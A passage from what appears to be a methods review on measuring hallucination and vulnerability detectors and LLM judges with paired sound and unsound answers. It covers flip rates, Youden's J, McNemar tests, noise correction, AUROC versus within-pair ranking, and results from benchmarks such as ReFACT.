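J is 0 for every p, but the share of correct flips depends on p and is highest, at 0.25, for a fair coin, so a coin can look surprisingly good on that measure. On PrimeVul, random guessing produced correct flips on 22.7% of pairs, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* concludes that GPT-4 did no better than guessing. But guessing also produced reversed flips on 24.7% of pairs, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4. J was about −0.02 for guessing and 0.05 for GPT-4, a weak result but not the same as guessing. In the newer tests by Cichoń and Dmitruk, 65 of the 68 models had fewer correct flips than a fair coin would. Cichoń and Dmitruk instead compare each model's J with 0,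 and the 95% interval included 0 for 37 of the models.

A detector that always flags does even better on F1, another popular measure. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. Half the versions in a paired test are unsound, so flagging everything gives a sensitivity of 1, a precision of 0.5 and, as *AEGIS* notes, an F1 of 0.67. In the table of four models, gpt-5.2 has the lowest J but the highest F1, 0.672, because it flagged both functions in 82% of pairs. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, Cichoń and Dmitruk found a rank correlation of 0.86 between F1 and the share of pairs with both functions flagged, but only 0.16 between F1 and correct flips.

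### Choosing a denominator

If a detector already flags the sound version, a correct flip is impossible. Some testers may therefore want to leave such pairs out and report a conditional rate:

conditional correct flip rate = a / specificity = a / (a + c)

Among pairs where the detector passed the sound version, the share with a correct flip is 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00 for the three detectors with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7. If a detector's verdicts on the two versions are independent, this share equals its sensitivity, because passing the sound version doesn't affect the chance that it flags the other one.

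Other denominators are possible, and the choice can reverse a comparison. The table applies four of them to two of the code models.

| Correct flips as a share of | gpt-5.2 | claude-opus-4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 11% | 18% |
| pairs where the model passed the sound version | 69% | 40% |
| pairs where the model flagged the unsound version | 12% | 25% |
| all flips | 85% | 90% |

The conditional rate alone would make gpt-5.2 look much better than claude-opus-4.8, but it leaves out the 84% of pairs in which gpt-5.2 flagged the repaired function. gpt-5.2's conditional rate of 69% is therefore based on only 162 of the 1,000 pairs, which makes it less precise than a rate based on all of them.

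Dividing a by the sensitivity gives the share of flagged unsound versions that the detector would have passed without the error. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity, and they call a divided by the specificity the probability of sufficiency. In their terms, an error is necessary if the flag would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if introducing it would turn a pass into a flag.

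This partly answers the earlier question of how many of GPT-6 Sol's 887 correct flags on RAGTruth would have remained after a correction. If GPT-6 Sol flagged the corrected versions as often as it flagged the other sound answers in the benchmark, 29% of the time, the bounds on a imply that about 215 to 271 of the 887 flags would remain. This assumption may well be wrong, because a corrected answer keeps the length, style and topic of the faulty one, which may have made a flag more likely, and only a paired test can check it.

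Another option is to divide a flip rate by the highest value it could have reached. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, does this because a model that gets most questions right has little room to change its answers. For detectors, the divisor would be 1 − |sensitivity − specificity|. This raises gpt-5.2 from 0.13 to 0.56 and claude-opus-4.8 from 0.20 to 0.27, so the order changes again. The scaled figure can help explain a low flip rate, but on its own it would hide that gpt-5.2 almost always gives the same verdict.

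### Sampling error

All these rates come from a limited number of pairs, so part of any result is luck. McNemar's test checks whether a detector flags unsound versions more often than sound ones, or less often, by more than chance would explain. Its null hypothesis is that the two rates are equal, which means J = 0. Pairs with two identical verdicts add equally to both rates, so the test ignores them. If J is really 0, each remaining pair is as likely to be a correct flip as a reversed one. With A correct flips and D reversed flips, the test statistic is:

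z = (A − D) / √(A + D)

A z value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. PrimeVul's test set has 564 pairs, so the percentages for GPT-4 correspond to 73 correct flips and 47 reversed ones. This gives z = 26/√120 = 2.37 and a p-value of about 0.02. If the pairs are independent, GPT-4 told flawed code from repaired code slightly better than chance, even though random guessing would get more pairs completely right.

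When flips are few, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a medical study in which 16 of 161 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The formula above gives a p-value of 0.033, but an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.053. The exact test is too conservative. Across 9,595 simulated settings with no real difference, its false positive rate averaged about 2%, compared with the intended 5%. The formula's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but was never higher than 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. It gives a p-value of 0.035 in the medical example, and its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in the simulations.

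A detector can have a small p-value and still be poor. Sixteen correct flips and six reversed ones give the same p-value whether they come from 161 pairs or 10,000, but J would be 0.06 with 161 pairs and 0.001 with 10,000. So a tester should also report J with its standard error.

To calculate the standard error, score each pair +1 for a correct flip, −1 for a reversed flip and 0 for two identical verdicts. The average score is a − d, or J. The average of the squared scores is a + d, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so for n independent pairs:

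standard error of J = √[(a + d − (a − d)²) / n]

For claude-opus-4.8, the standard error is √[(0.196 − 0.158²) / 1,000], or 0.013. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.158, from 0.13 to 0.18.

With separate samples of n sound and n unsound answers, the variance of J would be:

[sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + specificity × (1 − specificity)] / n

Pairing changes this variance by 2(a − sensitivity × specificity) / n. It therefore narrows the interval when correct flips are rarer than they would be if the verdicts were independent, and widens it when they are more common. With 100 pairs, the three detectors with a J of 0.5 have standard errors of 0.050 without reversed flips, 0.061 with independent verdicts (the same as for separate samples) and 0.081 with as many reversed flips as possible.

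Pairing usually narrows the interval because the two versions share a topic, a length and a style. If these make the detector more likely to flag one version, they also make it more likely to flag the other, and the effect cancels in the difference. For claude-opus-4.8, separate samples would have needed about 2,650 functions of each kind to match the precision of 1,000 pairs. Pairing would widen the interval if verdicts tended to differ within a pair, which could happen if a judge saw both versions in the same conversation and avoided giving the same verdict twice.

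### Comparing detectors and handling related pairs

Two detectors tested on the same pairs need a comparison pair by pair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general method. For each pair, subtract one detector's score (+1, 0 or −1) from the other's, and calculate the standard error from these differences. If r is the correlation between the two detectors' scores, the result is:

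standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 r SE₁ SE₂)

Suppose two detectors have J values of 0.50 and 0.40 on the same 200 pairs, and each detector's per-pair scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in J is 0.10 ± 0.12, which includes 0. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, because both detectors tend to miss the same errors, the interval narrows to 0.10 ± 0.08 and no longer includes 0.

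Even with this method, small differences may not be meaningful. Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked seven models by correct flips on each of six benchmarks and compared adjacent models in each ranking. Only 3 of the 36 differences could be distinguished from 0.

All the formulas so far assume that the pairs are independent. They often are not, because a tester can make many unsound versions from one base answer, as SummEdits does. If the detector flags the base answer about the ferry, every pair that uses it is either a reversed flip or has both versions flagged. Ten edits of the ferry answer give ten verdicts on unsound versions but only one on a sound version.

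If each record has m pairs and the scores of pairs from the same record have a correlation of r, the true standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)r) times the value from the simple formula. For 50 records with ten edits each, a J of 0.5 and a flip rate of 0.62, the simple formula gives 0.027 because it assumes that all 500 pairs are independent. With a correlation of 0.3, the true value is about 0.052. Miller found an even larger gap on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

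A tester can avoid choosing a value for the correlation by resampling whole records, a method called the clustered bootstrap. In the example above, the tester draws 50 records at random with replacement, keeps all the edits of each one, and recalculates J. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, resample whole test items 10,000 times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

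### What to report

The flip rate, sensitivity and specificity together are enough to rebuild the four-outcome table. With J = sensitivity + specificity − 1:

a = (flip rate + J) / 2

d = (flip rate − J) / 2

b = sensitivity − a

c = specificity − a

Other combinations of published figures leave gaps.

| A report gives | A reader can recover | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | J, and bounds on the flip rate and correct flips | All four outcomes |
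| Flip rate and correct flip rate | Reversed flips and J | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Flip rate, sensitivity and specificity | All four outcomes and all the conditional rates | Standard errors |
| Counts of the four outcomes | All of these, plus McNemar's test and the standard error for independent pairs | Effects of related pairs |
| Both verdicts for every pair, with a record number | All of these, plus clustered intervals and comparisons with other detectors on the same pairs | |

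The gap in the second row can be large. A flip rate of 0.62 and a correct flip rate of 0.56 give a J of 0.50, but the sensitivity could be anywhere from 0.56, if the detector passes both versions in every remaining pair, to 0.94, if it flags both.

Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing all four outcome rates and J with an interval, and ranking two models only if the interval for their difference excludes 0. A report also needs a count of missing verdicts, because the four rates no longer add up to 1 if the detector sometimes fails to answer. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, gpt-5.2 gave no verdict on 19% of attempts with an output limit of 1,024 tokens, but always gave one with a limit of 32,768. The "Judge Card", a reporting template by Weng and colleagues, includes the rule for reading a verdict from the output, the number of repeated runs, the exact version of the model and the date of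 the test.

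## Changes that should not alter the verdict, and random variation

A program that passes an answer only if every sentence in it appears word for word in the source would pass "A fuel leak may have caused the failure", which is copied from the ferry report, and flag "A fuel leak caused the failure". If a test copies all its sound answers from the source and changes a word in each to make the unsound versions, this program gets a sensitivity, specificity and J of 1. But it also flags "A fuel leak may have caused the breakdown", which is just as sound as the original. Pairs of one sound and one unsound version can't reveal that the program flags every edit.

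A detector makes an unwarranted flip when it changes its verdict between two sound versions of an answer. The unwarranted flip rate is the share of pairs of sound versions on which this happens. To measure it, a tester needs the sound variant in each paired record.

### Stable under sound changes, responsive to unsound ones

A good detector keeps its verdict under a sound change and changes it under an unsound one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, state this requirement for language-model judges and give each half its own rate:

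S = share of sound changes that leave the verdict as it was

R = share of unsound changes that alter the verdict

S is 1 minus the unwarranted flip rate. Chen and colleagues prove that S puts no limit on R, so a detector's stability can't tell us whether it catches errors. Averaging S and R doesn't solve this, because a detector that never changes its verdict, one that changes it after every edit, and a coin toss all average 0.5.

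Like the flip rate, S and R do not depend on whether the verdicts are right, so a detector that is always wrong scores 1 on both. The stricter three-version score is the share of records in which the detector passes both the base answer and the sound variant and flags the unsound variant.

| Detector | S | R | Three-version score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags, or always passes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
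| Passes only copied sentences (base answers copied from the source) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that flags a random third of all answers gets 4/27 of the records right, about 15%, which is slightly better than flipping a coin for each answer. The score also falls as records contain more versions. If a detector classifies each version correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets 73% of three-version records right but only 59% of five-version records. Scores are therefore comparable only between records with the same number of versions.

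Chen and colleagues measured S and R for seven judges on scientific claims. The unsound changes made a claim go further than its evidence, for example by removing a "may", and the sound ones changed its layout, register or word order. Each judge graded the claims, and the researchers turned the grades into verdicts using a threshold that kept S at 90% or more. On average, the judges kept their verdict under 94.5% of the sound changes (S) but changed it under 31.9% of the unsound ones (R). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 56.1%.

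The same study shows that a change intended to be sound may not be. Chen and colleagues planned two other kinds of sound change, both of which made a sentence longer. An early batch contained fillers such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence may not support. After the researchers removed these, one of the three annotators still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim. The researchers left out both kinds because the annotators agreed too rarely.

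*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests a judge by editing the answers it grades. The software rewrites answers so that the right verdict changes. It also makes edits that should not change the verdict, by paraphrasing answers, altering their spacing, and making them longer or shorter. To measure random variation, it sends exact duplicates. The paper's own trial used only 10 items per test on most benchmarks, so one verdict could move a result by ten percentage points.

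### Equal specificity does not mean stable verdicts

Measuring specificity separately on a set of original answers and a set of their paraphrases does not show how many verdicts changed. A detector that passes 90% of 1,000 correct answers and 90% of their paraphrases raises 100 false alarms on each set. No verdict changes if the same 100 answers are flagged both times, but 200 of the 1,000 verdicts change if the two groups of flagged answers do not overlap.

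In general, if the specificity is s₁ on the base answers and s₂ on the sound variants, then:

|s₁ − s₂| ≤ unwarranted flip rate ≤ min(s₁ + s₂, 2 − s₁ − s₂)

If specificity is 0.9 on both the original and the paraphrased answers, the unwarranted flip rate can be anything from 0 to 0.2. If the two verdicts are independent, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With 1,000 correct answers, 90 of the 100 false alarms on the originals would then disappear after paraphrasing, and 90 new ones would appear on other answers. Only very high specificity guarantees stable verdicts. At 0.99 on both sets, the unwarranted flip rate can't exceed 0.02.

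The difference between the two specificities, s₁ − s₂, shows the net direction of the flips. It equals the share of pairs that go from pass to flag minus the share that go from flag to pass. If most flips go from pass to flag, the edit makes the detector stricter. If equal numbers go in each direction, specificity stays the same however many flips there are.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts flips of this kind for judges that decide whether a text is biased. The researchers disturb the text without changing its meaning and compare each judge's verdict with its verdict on the clean text. They chose this baseline because the judges already lean in different directions on clean text. It removes a judge's constant leaning but not random variation, since a second run on the clean text might also give a different verdict.

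### How much verdicts vary by chance

The noise rate is the share of inputs that get different verdicts when a detector judges them twice. A fixed classifier on one computer may have a noise rate of 0. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable word, but the output of models on shared servers can still vary. One suspected cause is that a server processes many requests together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded.

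In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, asking them to choose the better of two answers rather than to find hallucinations. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so roughly one item in eight accounted for all of its variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar concentration at temperature 1, where each of two judges had flip rates above 20% on eight of 29 questions.

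*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) gives a measurement closer to hallucination detection. It used a judge that searched the web and labelled each citation real, fabricated or unverifiable. The judge later labelled 500 of the citations again, using byte-identical prompts. Half of these citations came from an early period of the study and half from a later period when the judge had been searching less. After weighting to match the full set of citations, 16.9% of the early labels and 16.3% of the later ones changed.

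Only 9 of the 500 citations went directly from real to fabricated or back. The other 72 changes involved the label "unverifiable", so the noise rate depends heavily on how a tester turns three labels into two verdicts. The unweighted counts give:

| How the tester counts "unverifiable" | Changed verdicts | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate verdict | 81 | 16.2% |
| As a pass | 63 | 12.6% |
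| As a flag | 27 | 5.4% |

These figures may reflect changes in the search results between the two runs as well as the model's own randomness. Naboulsi also found signs of a lasting shift. Across all 31,980 citations the judge checked, the share it labelled fabricated rose from 37% in the first period to 49% when the judge was searching less. The share was still 50% after the searching had recovered, although the mix of citations had hardly changed.

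If testers have all the base answers judged in one week and all the variants in the next, a shift like this will look like an effect of the edits. Testers should mix the versions together and have them judged over the same period. Reruns made within a few minutes of each other would miss such a shift and underestimate the noise rate.

### Subtracting the noise

Some of the flips in any paired test would have happened without an edit. The excess flip rate is an attempt to remove them:

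excess flip rate = flip rate − noise rate

The correction can change which judge looks more stable. When Weng and colleagues gave judges of AI safety reworded instructions, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 8% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 4%, so GPT-5.4-mini looked less stable. But it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when nothing was different, compared with 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their excess flip rates were 1.1% and 3.6%, so Claude Haiku 4.5 looked less stable after the correction.

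Subtraction does not recover the share of verdicts that the edit itself changed, however. Let F be the share of pairs on which the verdicts would differ without noise. Let q be the probability that noise reverses the comparison, either by hiding a real difference or by creating a false one. Then:

observed flip rate = F(1 − q) + (1 − F)q = F + q(1 − 2F)

observed flip rate − q = F(1 − 2q)

The excess flip rate is therefore too low whenever F is above 0 and q is between 0 and 0.5. If noise reverses each verdict independently with probability e, it changes whether the two verdicts match only when it reverses exactly one of them, so q = 2e(1 − e). Two runs on an identical input differ with the same probability, so the noise rate is a direct estimate of q.

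If F = 0.30 and q = 0.10, 300 of 1,000 pairs would differ without noise. Noise hides 30 of these differences and creates 70 false ones among the other 700 pairs, so the tester observes 340 flips. Subtracting q × 1,000 = 100 leaves 240, which is 60 too few. Dividing the remaining rate, 0.24, by 1 − 2q = 0.8 gives the correct value of 0.30.

With sound changes, this error makes noisier detectors look more stable. If two detectors both have an F of 0.30 but have noise rates of 1% and 20%, their excess flip rates are 0.294 and 0.18. Weng and colleagues prove that their estimate of the excess flip rate is unbiased, but this means only that, on average, it equals the flip rate minus the noise rate, and that difference is still smaller than F.

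Dividing by 1 − 2q works only if every pair has the same q, and Ayyagari's results suggest that this is unrealistic. Suppose that an eighth of the pairs have a q of 40% and the rest have a q of zero, so the average is 5%. Suppose also that the edit really changes the verdict on 10% of all pairs, all of them noisy. This is plausible because a small edit most easily tips a verdict that was already close. The excess flip rate is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.8), or 2%, and dividing by 1 − 2 × 0.05 raises it only to 2.2%, far below the true 10%.

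The excess flip rate is still useful for checking whether an edit has any effect, because under this model it is 0 when F is 0. Testers can also subtract the flip rate under a control edit, a change of about the same size that should not alter the verdict. This removes both the noise and the detector's general reaction to edited text. For Chen and colleagues' judges, the result is 31.9 − 5.5 = 26.4 percentage points.

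### Repeated runs and majority verdicts

A better remedy, where practical, is to run the detector several times on each version and compare the majority verdicts. In the example with F = 0.30 and q = 0.10, random variation has a 5.3% chance of reversing a single verdict but only a 0.8% chance of reversing the majority of three. Using the majority lowers q to 0.016 and the observed flip rate to 0.306, which is close to the true value of 0.30 without any subtraction.

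Close cases need more runs. If q is 40%, each verdict has a 28% chance of being reversed. Three runs lower this to 19% and nine runs to about 7%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs of a judge, and Weng and colleagues recommend six when the results for individual items matter most.

Majority verdicts are especially useful for the three-version score and the table of four paired outcomes, because both classify individual records and a single subtraction can't correct a misclassified record. A detector that would be perfect without noise gets a three-version score of only 0.85 if its noise rate is 10%. But if the developer will run the detector only once per answer, the test should also report the single-run score, because users will get the noisy verdicts.

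Repeated runs can't remove an unwarranted flip that a detector makes every time. A vote among different detectors might, because Weng and colleagues found that their judges seldom flipped on the same items. They calculate that if three judges flip independently, each with probability u, the probability that their majority flips is at most 3u², or 0.75% when u is 5%. The calculation assumes that two judges must flip to change the majority, but one flip can be enough if the judges were split two to one at first.

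### Safety judges with reworded policies

In their main study, Weng and colleagues tested stability and responsiveness and measured noise. They edited the judge's instructions and left the material being judged unchanged. The judges assessed safety, not hallucination, so the results do not show how often hallucination detectors change their verdicts when they should not. The closest equivalent for hallucination would be to reword its definition in a judge's prompt.

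Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written policy, then decided whether the agent had acted safely. The researchers reworded the policy in three ways that should not change the verdict: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the strength of its commands. Even so, one published example replaces "authorization" with "consent", which a lawyer might not accept as a synonym.

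To test responsiveness, the researchers switched from a strict policy to a lenient one on the same risks. They estimated noise from three runs per item at temperature 0.

| Judge | Noise rate | Excess flip rate, all equivalent rewrites | Highest excess for one kind of rewrite | Flip rate, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
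| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (added later) | 6.3% | −0.8% | 0.0% | 59.0% |

The paper's summary gives 9.1% of verdicts above noise as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite. That is DeepSeek's result when the exceptions came first, but Gemini's result for changed sentence structure is higher, at 10.4%. In one case, DeepSeek judged an agent's republishing of a health article safe in all three runs with the original policy. When the policy used synonyms, it judged the same actions unsafe, citing copyright.

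Switching to a lenient policy changed 32 to 71% of the four original judges' verdicts, and 397 of the 398 flips went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Every judge reacted several times more strongly to this real change than to the cosmetic ones, so Weng and colleagues' numbers do not support their conclusion that the judges react to both with "comparable strength".

GPT-5.6 Sol showed no excess flips under equivalent rewrites. Its score was slightly negative, at −0.8%, which may come from the way the flips were counted. Weng and colleagues appear to compare each verdict under a rewritten policy with the majority of the three original runs, but calculate noise by comparing single runs. A majority varies less than a single run, so subtracting this noise rate overcorrects. With a 6.3% noise rate spread evenly over the items, a judge unaffected by the rewrites would score about −2.8%. GPT-5.6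 Sol's −0.8% could therefore hide a small real effect.

GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more often under equivalent rewrites of the policy than when it judged the same input again. The researchers still rate it as "fragile", because 31% of its flips came from equivalent rewrites in cases where human labels agreed. For the four smaller judges, this share was 18 to 43%. These shares include flips caused by noise, so much of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31% is probably random variation.

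The results also depended on the policy and the date of the test. GPT-5.4-mini had the smallest excess flip rate of the four original judges under the first policy but the largest, 6.1%, under the second. When the researchers later repeated the original test, Gemini's noise rate had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, possibly because the provider had updated the model.

Some studies report Cohen's kappa instead of a flip rate. Kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts beyond what chance would produce. Weng and colleagues show how the two are related. If the detector flags a share f₁ of the first versions and f₂ of the second, then:

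κ = 1 − flip rate / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

For the detector with a specificity of 0.9 on both the originals and the paraphrases, f₁ and f₂ are both 0.1 and pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 1 if no verdict changes, 0 at a flip rate of 0.18, which independent verdicts would give, and −0.11 at the maximum flip rate of 0.2. Kappa does not subtract noise, so a low value between two sound versions may mean only that the detector's verdicts would also change between runs on identical text.

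## Scores, thresholds and judging two answers side by side

The flip rates and error rates above are based on the detector's verdicts, not the scores behind them. When a paper reports that a detector can "tell apart" the two answers in a pair, it may mean that the verdict changes from pass to flag, that the unsound version gets the higher score, or that the detector picks out the unsound version when given both together. A detector can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

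Here are the scores of an imaginary detector on three paired records, with a threshold of 0.45.

| Record | Sound version | Unsound version | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | both passed |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | correct flip |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | both flagged |

The within-pair ranking rate is the share of pairs in which the unsound version gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here it is 3/3, although only one pair in three flips correctly. AUROC also compares versions from different records, which makes nine comparisons. The unsound score of 0.2 is higher than one sound score, 0.5 is higher than two and 0.8 is higher than all three, so AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67.

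The error adds 0.1 to the score in every record, but the sound versions' scores are 0.3 apart. Record 3's sound version scores higher than the unsound versions of the other two records, perhaps because its subject is obscure or it is full of technical terms that tend to raise the detector's score. Comparing scores within a pair cancels the effect of whatever the two versions share, while AUROC and a common threshold do not.

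### Why the two rankings disagree

With n records, AUROC averages n² comparisons, and only n of them are between two versions from the same record. If W is the within-pair ranking rate and C is the share of comparisons between different records that come out right, then:

AUROC = W/n + (1 − 1/n) C

In the example, C is 3/6, so AUROC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. With 1,000 records, W would have a weight of only 1/1,000 in the AUROC. Suppose a detector ranks every pair correctly, but its scores always differ more between records than within them. On 100 records, its AUROC would be 0.505, hardly better than chance.

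AUROC can also be higher than W. Suppose the sound versions in three pairs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the matching unsound versions score 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Only in the third pair does the sound version score higher, so W is 2/3. AUROC compares every unsound version with every sound one, and only one of those nine comparisons fails (0.5 against 0.6), so AUROC is 8/9.

There is a limit to how far apart they can be. If a detector ranks two pairs correctly, at least one of the two comparisons between those records must also be right. (If the first unsound score is below the second sound score, the second unsound score must be above the first sound one.) If it ranks both pairs wrongly, at most one of the two comparisons can be right. For many records without ties, this gives:

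W²/2 ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − W)²/2

A perfect W therefore guarantees only that AUROC is at least 0.5, and a W of 0.5 is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.13 to 0.88. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that in the BUMP tests of edited news summaries, the measures that best separated sound summaries from unsound overall were not always the most consistent within pairs.

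A detector can score well on an ordinary benchmark just by telling easy questions from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with an easy question, for which nine of ten answers are correct, and a hard question, for which one of ten is. A model that assigns a certainty of 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.9, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question. In a paired test, each record contains as many sound versions as unsound ones, so a score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The paper proposes calculating AUROC within each question and averaging the results. When every question has one sound and one unsound answer, that average is the within-pair ranking rate.

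### Moving the threshold

A pair flips correctly when the threshold falls between its two scores. In the next table, only the three-record detector's threshold changes.

| Threshold | Correct flips | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 of 3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.90 | 0 of 3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |

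No pair flips at 0.5, the threshold Liu and colleagues used for their judges. No single threshold flips more than one pair, although a separate threshold for each record would flip all three. A low flip rate can therefore come from a badly placed threshold, from scores that differ too much between records, or from a detector that does not react to the error, and the flip rate alone doesn't show which.

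If scores run from 0 to 1, each pair flips at the thresholds between its two scores, a range as wide as the gap between them. Averaged over all thresholds, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) therefore equals the average amount by which the unsound answer's score exceeds the sound one's. That average is 0.1 here, so the threshold of 0.45, which gives a J of 1/3, is a lucky choice.

However, this average depends on the scale of the scores. Squaring all six scores leaves W and AUROC unchanged, but the middle pair becomes 0.16 and 0.25 and no longer flips at a threshold of 0.45, nor does any other pair. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it does not depend on the scale, and the confidence that language models report is often badly scaled.

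In an early version of their paper on ReFACT, the benchmark of altered science answers, Wang and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method, with Google's open model Gemma-3-27B and got an AUROC of 0.54. At the default threshold, the detector flagged 91% of the unsound answers and about 87% of the sound ones, the latter calculated from the published accuracy. After tuning, it flagged 58% of the unsound answers and about 51% of the sound ones. The detector was almost useless at both settings, but by the bounds given earlier, its flip rate could not have exceeded about 22% at the default threshold and could have been as high as about 90% after tuning.

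Even with a more informative score, a threshold that catches most errors can also discard many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that AUROC for models' confidence on realistic factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. That share fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

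A tester should set the threshold using other records before the test, and preferably also publish the flip rate across a range of thresholds. Choosing the threshold that produces the most correct flips on the test pairs would make the detector look more responsive than it will be in use.

### What a side-by-side test should gain

A judge that sees both versions and is asked which one contains the error doesn't need a common threshold. If it chose the version it would score higher when seeing each one separately, its accuracy would be W, and the three-record detector would get every pair right.

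There is also a natural minimum. Suppose a judge considers each version separately, picks the flagged one if it flags only one, and tosses a coin if the verdicts are the same. With a, b, c and d again standing for the shares of correct flips, both flagged, both passed and reversed flips:

accuracy = a + (b + c)/2 = (1 + a − d)/2 = (1 + J)/2

If a judge labels the two versions separately and guesses when both get the same label, its expected accuracy at picking the unsound one is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. This is also its accuracy on single answers when half of them are unsound. So a judge whose accuracy falls when it sees the two versions together would do better by labelling them separately and guessing when the labels match.

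### ReFACT

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They started with 10,282 questions and answers from Reddit's r/AskScience forum, taking only the best-rated answer to each well-rated question and requiring a combined length of 500 to 1,000 characters. Gemma-2-27B, an earlier Google model, then corrupted the answers in one of two ways. For a negation, it reversed each factual sentence in turn and chose the most plausible result. For an entity replacement, it picked a technical term that did not appear in the question and replaced every mention of it with a wrong term. In one record, a frog's "osmotic equilibrium" with seawater became "osmotic disequilibrium".

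Three annotators checked the corrupted answers, and the researchers kept only those that at least two accepted as coherent, relevant, false and correctly marked. In a batch of 400, about 58% passed. The annotators agreed on 73% of their judgements in a sample of 100, which is respectable, but some cases may still be doubtful. The finished benchmark has 1,001 records, 527 with a negation and 474 with a replaced term. Wang and colleagues note in the project's online repository that 16.5% of the records have errors in more than one place, because the replaced term occurs several times.

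Wang and colleagues gave nine models one answer at a time and asked whether all of it was correct. In a second test, they gave the models both versions of an answer in random order and asked which was correct. The specificities below are calculated from the published accuracy and sensitivity.

| Model | Sensitivity, alone | Specificity, alone | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, side by side | F1, alone | F1, side by side |
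|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 56% | 46% | 51% | 53% | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 54% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% | 72% | 65% | 71% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 75% | 67% | 71% | 56% | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33% | 65% | 49% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 79% | 52% | 48% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 44% | 67% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.39 |
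| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 83% | 62% | 59% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 68% | 67% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.53 |

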